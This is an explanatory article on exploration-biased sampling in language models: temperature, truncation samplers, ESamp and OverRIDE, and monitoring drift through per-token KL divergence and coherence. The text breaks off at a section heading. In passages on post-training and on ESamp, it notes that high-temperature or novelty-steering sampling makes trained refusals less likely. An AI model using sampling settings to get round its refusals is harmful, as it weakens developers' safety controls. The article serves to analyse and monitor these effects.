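# Out-of-distribution drift in novelty-seeking generation, and how to monitor it

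## What novelty-seeking sampling does, and what counts as off-distribution

Exploration-biased sampling means drawing outputs from a generative model after altering its probabilities so that improbable, varied or not-yet-seen outputs come up more often. People use it to get fresh ideas from a language model, to collect many attempts at a hard proof or program, and to propose new images and molecules. Some of the probability that a sampler takes away from the usual outputs goes to good unusual ones, but some goes to nonsense, wrong answers, and content that the developer trained the model to withhold. Drift is the movement of sampled outputs away from the distribution they are compared with, called the reference distribution.

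Language models usually answer the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" by comparing time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 responses from 15 models, and 80.5% made this comparison. A more novel and rather good answer is "Time is a dumbwaiter in the mansion of existence", which Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, obtained from the model Claude using their method for increasing variety. A broken answer might be "Time is unwavsystem river the of". This string is made up, but Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found the word "unwavsystem", along with "donsystem", among 1.1 million machine-written poems, apparently because a model had drawn the token "system" where "unwav'ring" and "don't" needed an apostrophe. They ran every model at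 its default settings, so some breakage occurs even without novelty-seeking sampling.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from it, appends the token and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

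$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. The commonest way to explore is to keep the draw and turn up the temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ nothing changes. Lower values sharpen the distribution until, near zero, it amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values flatten it. Suppose that after "Time is a" the token "river" has 90% of the probability, one good alternative has 9%, and a thousand useless tokens share the last 1% equally. The formula then gives:

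| Temperature | "river" | Good alternative | Useless tokens together | KL divergence from T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 58.4% | 12.6% | 29.1% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 21.5% | 6.8% | 71.7% | 2.74 |

At $T=2$, the good alternative is less likely than it was at the start, because probability has spread across a thousand useless tokens, each still unlikely on its own. The numbers in this example are invented, but real models show the same pattern. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined next-token distributions from 14 language models and describes a sharp head followed by a heavy tail in which valid and invalid tokens are mixed. Raising the temperature moves much of the probability taken from the head to the invalid tokens in that tail. The risk to the whole answer grows with its length, since every token is another chance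 to go wrong. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, only about 37% of thousand-token answers avoid a ruinous token.

The last column of the table holds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $q$, of the log ratio of each output's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes it. Some exploration methods include this divergence in their objective. For example, the sampler in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) maximises a novelty reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the unaltered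 model.

KL divergence describes a whole distribution. For a single text of $n$ tokens the usual figure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from four equally likely tokens. The $p$ in the formula can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text, so a perplexity figure means little unless we know which model computed it. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, sampled from a Llama 3.1 model, computed perplexity with an older Llama 2 model, and treated high values as a sign of noise.

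### Why people want exploration

Repeated samples from an unaltered model tend to reuse one idea. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world and got "Valparaíso, Chile" nearly every time. Matthews and Hamilton found the word "quiet" in 66% of the poems from one model and the opening "in twilight's hush" in 16.8% of the poems from another model family.

In creative work this is tiresome. Where the plan is to draw many samples and keep the best, it wastes money. The standard measure there is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $c$, then

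$$\mathrm{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-c)^k$$

A model that solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 0.1% will almost certainly solve the first within 64 attempts, but has only a 6% chance of solving the second. A sampler that lowers the first rate to 60% and raises the second to 3% does worse on single attempts, but it raises Pass@64 on the harder problem to 86%. Exploration offers this trade. Without it, extra samples can solve nothing new. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that a model writing proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, solved no additional theorems when its budget rose from 32 attempts to 64.

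Increasing exploration strength, the setting that controls the size of the departure, does not keep improving results. Zeng and colleagues tested three values of their setting on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Pass@64 rose from 40.0% at the weakest setting to 46.7% at the middle one, then fell to 30.0% at the strongest. The rise amounts to two problems, which could be luck, and the fall to five.

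Whether a sampler can help also depends on whether the model already gives alternatives some probability, which altered sampling can then raise. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) described the time metaphors from 25 models as forming just two clusters, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that. In their own pool, the weaver appears in 13.6% of answers, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and is followed by a long tail of metaphors that includes a glacier and a calligrapher. This tail overstates the variety, though, because much of it comes from five models that often gave several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

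### Four things to be far from

The same dispute shows why "off-distribution" is meaningless unless the distribution is specified. Jiang and colleagues measured sameness by turning each response into a vector that represents its meaning and taking the cosine similarity of pairs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They compared answers to the same prompt with a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11, and the models looked extremely uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, which score 0.70 to 0.72. The models' answers are still more similar than this stricter baseline, but by a much smaller margin.

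For a generative model, four references matter.

One distribution to compare outputs against is the training data, the text or images the model learned from. An output far from it is something people seldom produced. Closeness to the training data isn't necessarily a fault. People have used the river as a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so a model that repeats it may be reproducing a human habit. Nobody has established whether that explains the answers to the time prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers as a baseline but abandoned the baseline when they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

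The model's output at ordinary settings is a different reference from its training data, because a model does not reproduce its data evenly. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, put a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich in a fine-tuning set of about a thousand examples. They trained a Llama model on the set and sampled 100 time metaphors. Of these, 48% compared time to a river, and the model did not pick up the sandwich metaphor until the researchers repeated it five to seven times in the data. So a sentence can be in the training data and still almost never be sampled. The ordinary settings also need to be specified, because many systems discard improbable tokens by default and so never sample from the model's full distribution.

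Post-training also shapes a model's behaviour. In these stages, which follow the first bulk training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, give answers that people like, and refuse certain requests. Fortier and colleagues compared models after successive stages and found that their answers were already similar after the first, instruction tuning, and became only modestly more so later. Most of their prompts scored above 0.7 in mean similarity, but different ideas also score about 0.7 by the stricter yardstick, so their counts of individual metaphors are better evidence. Those counts suggest that the narrowness is latent in the original model and that post-training brings it out. Raising the temperature to avoid stock metaphors also makes refusals less likely, because both are high-probability continuations and the temperature formula doesn't distinguish between them.

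The last reference is the set of valid outputs: programs that pass their tests, molecules that can exist, sentences that answer the question. Banayeeanzade and colleagues write it as $V$ and define validity as the total probability that the model gives to its members. Diversity is then the effective number of valid outputs that the model reaches, as a share of all of them:

$$\mathrm{Val}(p) = \sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

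Here $\tilde p$ is the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs, and $H$ is its entropy, the average of $-\ln \tilde p$. The set $V$ becomes a distribution if we give every member equal weight, which is reasonable for random cities but much less so for poems.

An output can be near one of these and far from another. "Valparaíso, Chile" is valid and ordinary for the model, but returning it every time is far from an even draw over the world's cities. The dumbwaiter is far from the model's usual answers but works well as a metaphor. Troshin and colleagues give the opposite case, from a school arithmetic problem about the cost of sports gear. At one step, the most probable token was 20, which led to the correct total of 115. Sampling 30 at the same step produced the continuation "30 - 20 = 10" and an incorrect total of 105, although the text reads just as smoothly and every token in it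 is plausible to the model.

Novelty, incoherence and unsafety are therefore three separate properties. Novelty is distance from what the model, the data or the current batch of samples already contains. Incoherence is a breakdown of the text itself, and "donsystem" is incoherent but harmless. Safety depends on what the text would let somebody do. Clear instructions for making a poison can be old, fluent and easy to predict, so a check for high perplexity would not catch them. More variety also doesn't have to mean higher perplexity. On story continuations, the sampler of Zeng and colleagues scored slightly higher than plain sampling on a diversity index (1.67 against 1.62), while its perplexity was lower (3.55 against 4.08).

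### Improbable is not the same as atypical

Low probability is an unreliable sign of a strange output in high dimensions. The standard illustration is a normal distribution over many variables.

If a point's 100 coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero, but practically all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 10. According to the documentation of Stan, a language for statistical modelling, the squared distance from the centre follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. Its mean here is 100 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{200}$, so the distance is about 10, give or take $\sqrt{200}/(2 \times 10) \approx 0.7$. The density at the centre is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the density in the shell, but the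 region near the centre has so little volume that the chance of a sample landing within a distance of 5 is below one in ten trillion.

The shell is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the definition from information theory. A point $x$ is typical when its surprise, $-\ln p(x)$, is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the average surprise, which is the entropy:

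$$\left| -\ln p(x) - H[p] \right| \le \epsilon$$

For the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions this reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\left|d - \lVert x \rVert^2\right| \le \epsilon$, a shell around the radius $\sqrt{d}$.

Sampling the same density at $T=2$ means taking its square root and rescaling, which gives another Gaussian with variance 2 in every coordinate. The typical distance becomes $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1. This is about six standard deviations outside the original shell, so almost no sample from the heated distribution could pass for one from the original. Yet each coordinate changes little, with its standard deviation rising from 1 to 1.41, and the shift is clear only when all the coordinates are considered together. Long texts should behave similarly, and one small test supports this. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a model write random digits, the trade-off between validity and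 variety became harsher as the sequences lengthened from two digits to four.

Cooling also moves samples off the shell. At $T=0.5$ they sit near 7.1, about four standard deviations inside it, and as $T$ approaches 0 they collapse onto the centre. The centre is the most probable point, but it is atypical because ordinary samples lie near the shell, where each individual point is very improbable. Greedy decoding is the nearest equivalent of this limit in text.

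Trained models can also assign high density to atypical inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a model of clothing pictures that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though it never generated one. Another model, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. A rule that flags only low-probability outputs would miss both kinds of image. Checking typicality is harder for natural text or images than for the Gaussian, because nobody can write down the shell where typical samples lie. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy from training data and compare it with the average surprise of a batch. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality tests work for single outputs on distributions in general.

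## Choosing a sampler and calculating how far it moves the output

Samplers differ most in how they treat improbable tokens. Raising the temperature makes all of them more likely, while truncation samplers discard most of them before the draw. Newer methods such as Exploratory Sampling make particular improbable tokens more likely, usually ones that are hard to predict from earlier samples. We can calculate a sampler's effect on a single step by hand, and a serving program can log it for every token.

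### How temperature fills the tail

Raising the temperature can make a model sample unlikely tokens even when one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose that one token has 99.5% of the probability and a tail of 50,000 others have one in ten million each, or 0.5% in total. Setting $T=2$ takes the square root of each probability and renormalizes, so a tail token goes from about ten million times less likely than the top token to about 3,150 times less likely. Together, the tail tokens now receive 94% of the probability. Even at $T=1.3$, the model would pick a tail token about 17% of the time.

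At $T=0.7$ the same tail shrinks to 0.0005%. Most systems run near this end of the scale. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) puts the usual defaults between 0.6 and 1.0. Meta's configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B sets 0.6, and the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces set 1.0. The tail becomes a problem when someone raises the temperature to get more variety.

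### Truncation samplers and their cut-offs

The usual remedy is a truncation sampler. Some truncation samplers work on probabilities and others on logits, the raw scores $z_v$ that a model gives to tokens. The probability of token $v$ is proportional to $e^{z_v}$, and temperature divides every logit by $T$.

| Sampler | Tokens it keeps | Same tokens at every temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable tokens | Yes |
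| Top-p | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$ | No |
| Min-p | Tokens with at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's probability | No |
| Top-nσ | Tokens whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit | Yes |
| Min-k | Tokens above the steepest weighted drop in the sorted logits | Yes |

The last column assumes that the program applies temperature first and truncates afterwards. Top-k is unaffected because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Top-nσ is unaffected because the gaps between logits and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Min-p does change, and we can calculate by how much. After heating, it keeps a token $v$ when

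$$\left(\frac{p(v)}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1/T} \ge m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(v) \ge m^{T}\, p_{\max}$$

With $m=0.05$, the cut-off is 5% of the top token's original probability at $T=1$, 0.25% at $T=2$ and 0.0125% at $T=3$. Top-p loosens in a worse way. As the top tokens lose probability, the rule has to reach further into the tail to collect its quota. For the 50,000-token tail, the share left after each cut is:

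| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, 0.95 | Top-k, 40 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0 | under 0.001% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 17.2% | 12.8% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 1.2% | 0 |

At $T=1.3$, top-p admits about 35,000 tail tokens, while min-p excludes them all until the temperature reaches about 5.4. Top-k does well here only because only one token is acceptable. When hundreds are acceptable, its limit of 40 discards good ones.

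If truncation comes before temperature, top-p keeps only the top token in this example, however high the temperature. That order is the default in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, so "top-p 0.95 at temperature 1.3" can mean two quite different samplers. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most four points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At those temperatures, no truncation sampler beat plain sampling on models whose accuracy holds up at high temperature. The choice of cut-off and the order of operations matter mainly at high temperatures, which people looking for novelty are likely to use.

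Truncation also causes drift by making text too predictable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, used human-written text as its reference distribution and found that top-k samples were more probable than human writing and had a narrower vocabulary.

The two logit rules try to find the point where sensible candidates end and noise begins. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, observed that the logits at a step tend to split into a large bell-shaped mass of noise and a few informative tokens above it, and they set the threshold accordingly. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, objected that this standard deviation comes almost entirely from the noise tokens, which have little bearing on the choice among the leading candidates. Their alternative sorts the logits from $l_1$ down to $l_V$ and cuts after the position $i$ with the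 largest value of

$$w_i = \frac{l_i - l_{i+1}}{l_1 - l_V} \cdot \frac{1}{i}$$

If the sorted logits begin 10, 9, 3, 2.5 and end at −10, the first three values of $w_i$ are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.008, so Min-k keeps two tokens. The factor $1/i$ gives more weight to drops near the top of the list. Dividing by the range $l_1 - l_V$ doesn't affect which $w_i$ is largest, because the divisor is the same for all of them.

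The range does matter in a second part of the rule, which raises the number of kept tokens to $\tau/(l_1 - l_V)$, rounded down, if that is larger. With the default $\tau=3$, this keeps a second token only if the range is 1.5 or less, which means the most probable token in the vocabulary is at most 4.5 times as probable as the least. Real models rarely produce distributions this flat, which probably explains why accuracy barely changed when Ding and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 1 to 10. Their proof that temperature has no effect covers the steepest drop but not this fallback, which grows with $T$ if it is computed from logits already divided by $T$. Computing the whole cut-off before applying temperature, as their algorithm does, is safer.

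In tests on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters using top-p scored 76.3% at $T=1$, 46.6% at $T=2$ and 2.5% at $T=3$. With min-p it scored 75.4%, 62.7% and 28.8%. At $T=10$, it still scored 74.8% with min-k and 73.8% with top-nσ. The choice of model also matters a lot, since a Qwen3 model using top-p still scored 91.7% at $T=3$.

These results support logit cut-offs as protection against the tail, but they are little evidence about exploration. At $T=10$ the tokens that survive a cut are almost equally likely, so if accuracy hardly changes, the cut must usually be leaving one token, or several that lead to the same answer. Raising the temperature of such a sampler is safe partly because it has little effect. The evidence that Min-k improves on top-nσ is also weak. Human raters preferred Min-k in 75 of 200 pairs and top-nσ in 67, with 58 ties,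 which is not a significant difference. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a cut may remove the right answer when that answer is an obscure fact no more probable than noise.

All five rules depend only on the shape of the distribution. Two tokens with 50% each might be two good ways to continue a story, or two candidate sums of which one is wrong. Troshin and colleagues train a linear classifier on the model's internal states to distinguish such cases. For training data, they take correct solutions from greedy decoding, force a different token at one position, finish greedily, and record whether the answer is still correct. During sampling, the program decodes greedily where the classifier predicts a high risk of error and uses temperature with min-p elsewhere. This gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p alone, especially at high temperatures, but it requires training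 problems with checkable answers.

### Exploratory Sampling, step by step

Truncation also works the same way on the hundredth sample as on the first, even if the previous 99 all used the same idea. Exploratory Sampling (ESamp), from Zeng and colleagues, changes the probabilities according to what the system has already generated.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a vector called a hidden state. ESamp adds a small two-layer network, the distiller, that predicts the last layer's hidden state $h^L$ from the first layer's, $h^1$. The distiller starts with random weights and updates them after each generation step to reduce its squared prediction error, averaged over all the sequences being generated in parallel. The error soon becomes low in contexts similar to those the distiller has trained on but remains high in unfamiliar ones, so it serves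 as a novelty signal. Because all the sequences train the same distiller, a context that one sequence has reached also becomes less novel for the others.

ESamp then needs a score for each candidate token. The model's output head, the matrix that turns a final hidden state into logits, converts the true $h^L$ into the model's usual distribution $\pi$. The same head converts the distiller's prediction into a second distribution $q$. The novelty reward for token $v$ is the log ratio of the two:

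$$r(v) = \ln \pi(v) - \ln q(v)$$

The reward is positive when the model considers a token likelier than the distiller expected. Maximising this reward alone would put all the probability on the single most surprising token, so ESamp subtracts a penalty for leaving the original distribution. It looks for the distribution $\pi'$ that maximises

$$J(\pi') = \sum_v \pi'(v)\, r(v) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

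subject to the probabilities summing to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi'(v)$ to zero gives

$$r(v) - \alpha\left(\ln \frac{\pi'(v)}{\pi(v)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

and so $\pi'(v)$ is proportional to $\pi(v)\,e^{r(v)/\alpha}$. Writing $\beta$ for $1/\alpha$ and putting in the reward gives the sampling rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v) \;\propto\; \pi(v)\left(\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{\pi(v)^{1+\beta}}{q(v)^{\beta}}$$

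The exploration strength is $\beta$, which Zeng and colleagues usually set to 0.25. The solution is exact for one token at a time. It is optimal for whole texts only if a region yields no more reward after one sequence has visited it, which is approximately true for the distiller.

The table shows a step with three tokens and $\beta=0.5$. The distiller gives the first two tokens about the same probabilities as the model does, but gives the third a probability a thousand times lower. The last column shows a simpler rule that subtracts $\beta$ times the distiller's logits from the model's, which makes the new probability proportional to $\pi/q^\beta$.

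| Token | Model, π | Distiller, q | ESamp | Plain subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 90% | 87.4% | 41.9% |
| Alternative | 9.9% | about 10% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3.1% | 44.2% |

ESamp raises the rare token's probability from 0.1% to about 3%, and plain subtraction raises it to about 44%. Whether either increase is desirable depends on what the token is. A thousandfold gap between $\pi$ and $q$ can mean that the model has found a new idea or that a small network failed to learn something ordinary, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

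The two rules differ most when the distiller has learned the model's behaviour perfectly, so that $q=\pi$ and there is nothing new to find. ESamp then leaves the distribution unchanged, while plain subtraction gives $\pi^{1-\beta}$, which is temperature sampling at $T = 1/(1-\beta)$, or $T=2$ when $\beta=0.5$. If the distiller has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability, ESamp gives $\pi^{1+\beta}$, which lowers the temperature to $T = 1/(1+\beta)$, or 0.8 at the default strength.

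### What the ESamp experiments found

Zeng and colleagues compared the two rules on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

| Rule | β | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESamp | 0.1 | 6.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| ESamp | 0.25 | 6.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| ESamp | 0.5 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 30.0% |
| Plain subtraction | 0.1 | 6.7% | 29.5% | 40.0% |
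| Plain subtraction | 0.2 | 5.8% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Plain subtraction | 0.5 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from a rule that raises the model's temperature to about $T=2$. Its figures are consistent with four correct answers in 1,920 attempts, while blind guessing would give about two, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. ESamp degrades far less at the same strength. The best value of $\beta$ depends on the model. On the 2024 AIME, 0.25 gave the highest Pass@64 for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but 0.1 was best for the 4-billion-parameter model.

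In three runs of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different random seeds, ESamp's exploration lowered Pass@8 on the 2025 AIME from 51.4% with plain sampling to 46.2%. The methods tied at 16 attempts, and ESamp raised Pass@64 from 58.9% to 67.8%. Plain sampling is therefore the better choice on problems like these when only eight attempts are possible. ESamp caused no such loss on the 2024 problems, and it raised Pass@64 from 70% to 80%. The size of the 2025 gain is uncertain because other tables in the paper give ESamp's Pass@64 as 63.9%, which would reduce the gain from nine points to five.

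To test whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well, Zeng and colleagues replaced the distiller's error vector with random noise of equal length. Pass@64 returned to 70% on the 2024 problems, the same as plain sampling, and was 60.0% on the 2025 problems. So the direction of the error carries useful information. They also trained a distiller to predict the model's token probabilities instead of its hidden states, with the rest of the method unchanged. This version reached only 53.3% on the 2024 problems and 43.3% on the 2025 ones, well below plain sampling, which they attribute to noisy training signals from the tail of the vocabulary. The sampling rule magnifies any errors in $q$, so it gives no protection against a poor $q$.

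Filtering out unlikely tokens before ESamp adjusts probabilities can limit the damage. The open-source version can restrict its changes to tokens that have passed the usual truncation. In the three-token example, min-p at 0.05 would remove the rare token before ESamp could raise its probability. This is safer, but it also rules out the rarest ideas, good and bad.

### OverRIDE: suppressing earlier answers

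Another way to obtain $q$ is to train a copy of the model's output head on its previous answers. *Diverse Text Decoding via Iterative Reweighting* (Shi and Pan, 2026) does this with a method called OverRIDE. The ordinary model generates the first answer to a prompt. For each later round, a small adapter on the output head trains on the tokens sampled so far, and the sampler uses the ESamp formula with this adapted model as $q$. Tokens that the adapter has learned to predict become less likely in the next answer.

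Since $q$ is the original model plus a small correction, it stays close to $\pi$, and the formula changes the output probabilities only slightly at most steps. This may be why OverRIDE works reasonably well while the token-probability version of the ESamp distiller does not. OverRIDE's weakness is that it learns from particular tokens, so it may miss the same idea in different words.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, adding OverRIDE to top-p sampling at $T=1$ raised a Qwen2.5 model's Pass@10 from 85.5% to 88.5%. On competition mathematics, it rose from 87.2% to 87.6%. Shi and Pan also measured drift from human writing on continuations of news articles, using MAUVE, a score that is higher when a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. Adding OverRIDE to top-p at $T=0.6$ raised the score from 0.901 to 0.938, so the samples moved away from the model's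 usual output and towards human text. But when OverRIDE was added to greedy decoding, the Qwen model's score fell from 0.803 to 0.753.

### Does ESamp avoid the trade-off between diversity and coherence?

Zeng and colleagues claim that ESamp breaks this trade-off in creative writing. They had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model continue 2,000 stories, 16 times each. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different texts in a batch, and similarity with the mean cosine similarity between texts. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3 Flash ranked unlabeled batches from three of the samplers for diversity and quality, where 1 is best.

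| Sampler | Vendi score | Similarity | Perplexity | Diversity rank | Quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, T = 1 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 4.08 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Min-p | 1.56 | 0.62 | 3.93 | not ranked | not ranked |
| OverRIDE | 1.61 | 0.59 | 4.11 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| ESamp | 1.67 | 0.57 | 3.55 | 1.63 | 1.97 |

The claim about coherence rests on the perplexity column, which was computed with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A low score means that this model, a small relative of the one that wrote the stories, assigned them high probability. Predictable text can still be bad, as an example from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) shows. That paper scores text by subtracting a small model's log-probability from a large one's, which anticipates ESamp's use of $\pi/q$. In its example, a generated biography of an officer awards him one medal after another in nearly identical sentences, yet the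 large model gave the passage a higher likelihood than the human original or an ordinary sample.

Cooling could also explain the fall in perplexity. When the distiller predicts poorly, ESamp acts partly like sampling at a temperature of 0.8, which would lower perplexity without improving the writing. Cooling cannot explain the rise in diversity, so the distiller must have some other effect as well. But the comparison includes plain sampling only at $T=1$, and a run at 0.8 would have shown how much of the fall in perplexity comes from cooling alone. The random-noise control doesn't show this, because replacing the error vector with noise also removes the cooling.

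The judge ranked ESamp first for diversity but slightly below plain sampling for quality. The gain in diversity was small on the automatic measure, by which 16 continuations from either sampler count as fewer than two different texts. ESamp seems to have increased diversity with little loss of quality on these stories. The evidence does not show that there was no loss, or that the loss would stay small at a higher $\beta$.

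Zeng and colleagues report no safety tests in the main text or appendices. Such tests are particularly relevant to ESamp because it steers away from predictable patterns, and a refusal that recurs across a batch is such a pattern.

### Changing the context instead of the probabilities

We can also vary what the model reads instead of changing the sampling rule. In *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026) observed that placing a pancake recipe before a request for a poem produces a coherent poem with pancakes in it. Their method replaces the recipe with a random point in a space of meanings. An encoder turns the prompt into a vector, the program adds random noise to it, and a trained network called a projector converts the result into an artificial token that the language model reads along with the prompt.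 The model generates an answer normally, then rewrites it to fit the original request.

With 30 answers per prompt from a Mistral model, this method produced an average of 16.5 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 13.6 for G2, which steers token probabilities, and 6.8 for ordinary sampling. Its score on the benchmark's utility measure, which combines quality and novelty, was 3.73, lower than G2's 4.33. Using G2 for the first fifth of the answers and the new method for the rest gave the best result on both measures, 17.8 and 4.66. When Bystroński and colleagues switched off the final rewriting step in a similar test with 15 answers, diversity fell only from 10.7 to 10.1, but utility fell from 4.77 to 4.00. The rewriting step therefore repairs answers that have strayed from the request and adds little variety.

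The size of the noise is a poor measure of exploration strength here. Diversity stayed near 10.7 as the standard deviation of the noise went from 0.5 to 10,000, so an operator who reduced the noise a hundredfold might see no change. At the upper end, the noise overwhelms the prompt's own vector, and the model receives a token almost unrelated to the prompt. Bystroński and colleagues do not know why the answers remain usable, but they suggest that the projector or the language model's normalisation may pull extreme inputs back to a familiar range.

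### Logging the divergence of each token

Settings such as $T$, $\beta$ and a noise level are not directly comparable, and the same setting can have very different effects at different steps. KL divergence measures these effects on a common scale. Let $p_t$ be the unmodified model's distribution at step $t$, at $T=1$ with nothing truncated, and let $s_t$ be the distribution the sampler draws from. The divergence at that step is $D_t = \mathrm{KL}(s_t \,\|\, p_t)$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the 50,000-token tail, $D_t$ is 0.45 nats at $T=1.3$ and 4.76 at $T=2$. In the three-token example, it is 0.08 nats for ESamp and 2.42 for plain subtraction. The sum of $D_t$ over a text, averaged over many sampled texts, equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts.

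To log the divergence, the program must save the raw logits before temperature, penalties and truncation change them. It then computes $p_t$ from the raw logits and $s_t$ from the final ones, and sums $s_t(v) \ln \frac{s_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$ over the tokens that the sampler kept. Discarded tokens contribute nothing because $s_t$ is zero for them. The calculation takes little compute compared with running the model. ESamp's faster version blends the true and predicted hidden states and converts only the blend into logits, so the program must compute the raw logits separately.

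A program that can't store whole distributions can instead record the log ratio for the drawn token, $\ln s_t(y_t) - \ln p_t(y_t)$, which is an unbiased estimate of $D_t$. Single values are noisy and often negative, so only their average is useful. For sampling in a latent space, $p_t$ should come from a second pass of the model over the same text with the plain prompt and no artificial token. Once the model has rewritten an answer, $s_t$ no longer describes the final text, so the program can record only the final text's probability under the plain prompt.

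Logging two more numbers makes the divergence easier to interpret. The first is $m_t$, the probability that the unmodified model gave to the tokens kept after truncation. Truncation alone produces a divergence of $-\ln m_t$, so discarding 5% of the probability registers as only 0.05 nats, even if it removes tens of thousands of tokens. The second is the surprise of the drawn token under the unmodified model, $-\ln p_t(y_t)$, which shows which way the sampler has moved. Heating and cooling both raise the divergence, but heating raises the average surprise and cooling lowers it.

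The log should keep the highest values of $D_t$ as well as the mean, because a sampler that usually does nothing but occasionally promotes a very unlikely token can have a low mean. Small values also add up. At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 500 tokens accumulates 5 nats, which is enough for an event's probability to rise from 0.1% to about 80%. Most samplers will shift the probability of any particular event far less, but the divergence alone can't rule out a shift that large. It also measures only how strongly the sampler intervened, not the quality of the result, so a good metaphor and a broken word can add the same number of nats.

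## Testing whether text stays coherent

A divergence too small to notice in a log can still ruin long texts. Suppose a sampler raises the chance of a derailing token from 0.01% to 0.1% per step and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is only 0.0014 nats per token, but if the steps are independent, the chance that a 1,000-token text derails rises from about 10% to 63%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find how long a text can safely be. If each step goes right with probability $p$, the length at which a fraction $s$ of texts are still intact is

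$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, half of all texts will have derailed by about token 693. Keeping 95% of 1,000-token texts intact requires a rate of no more than one derailing token in about 19,500.

### Why one error leads to more

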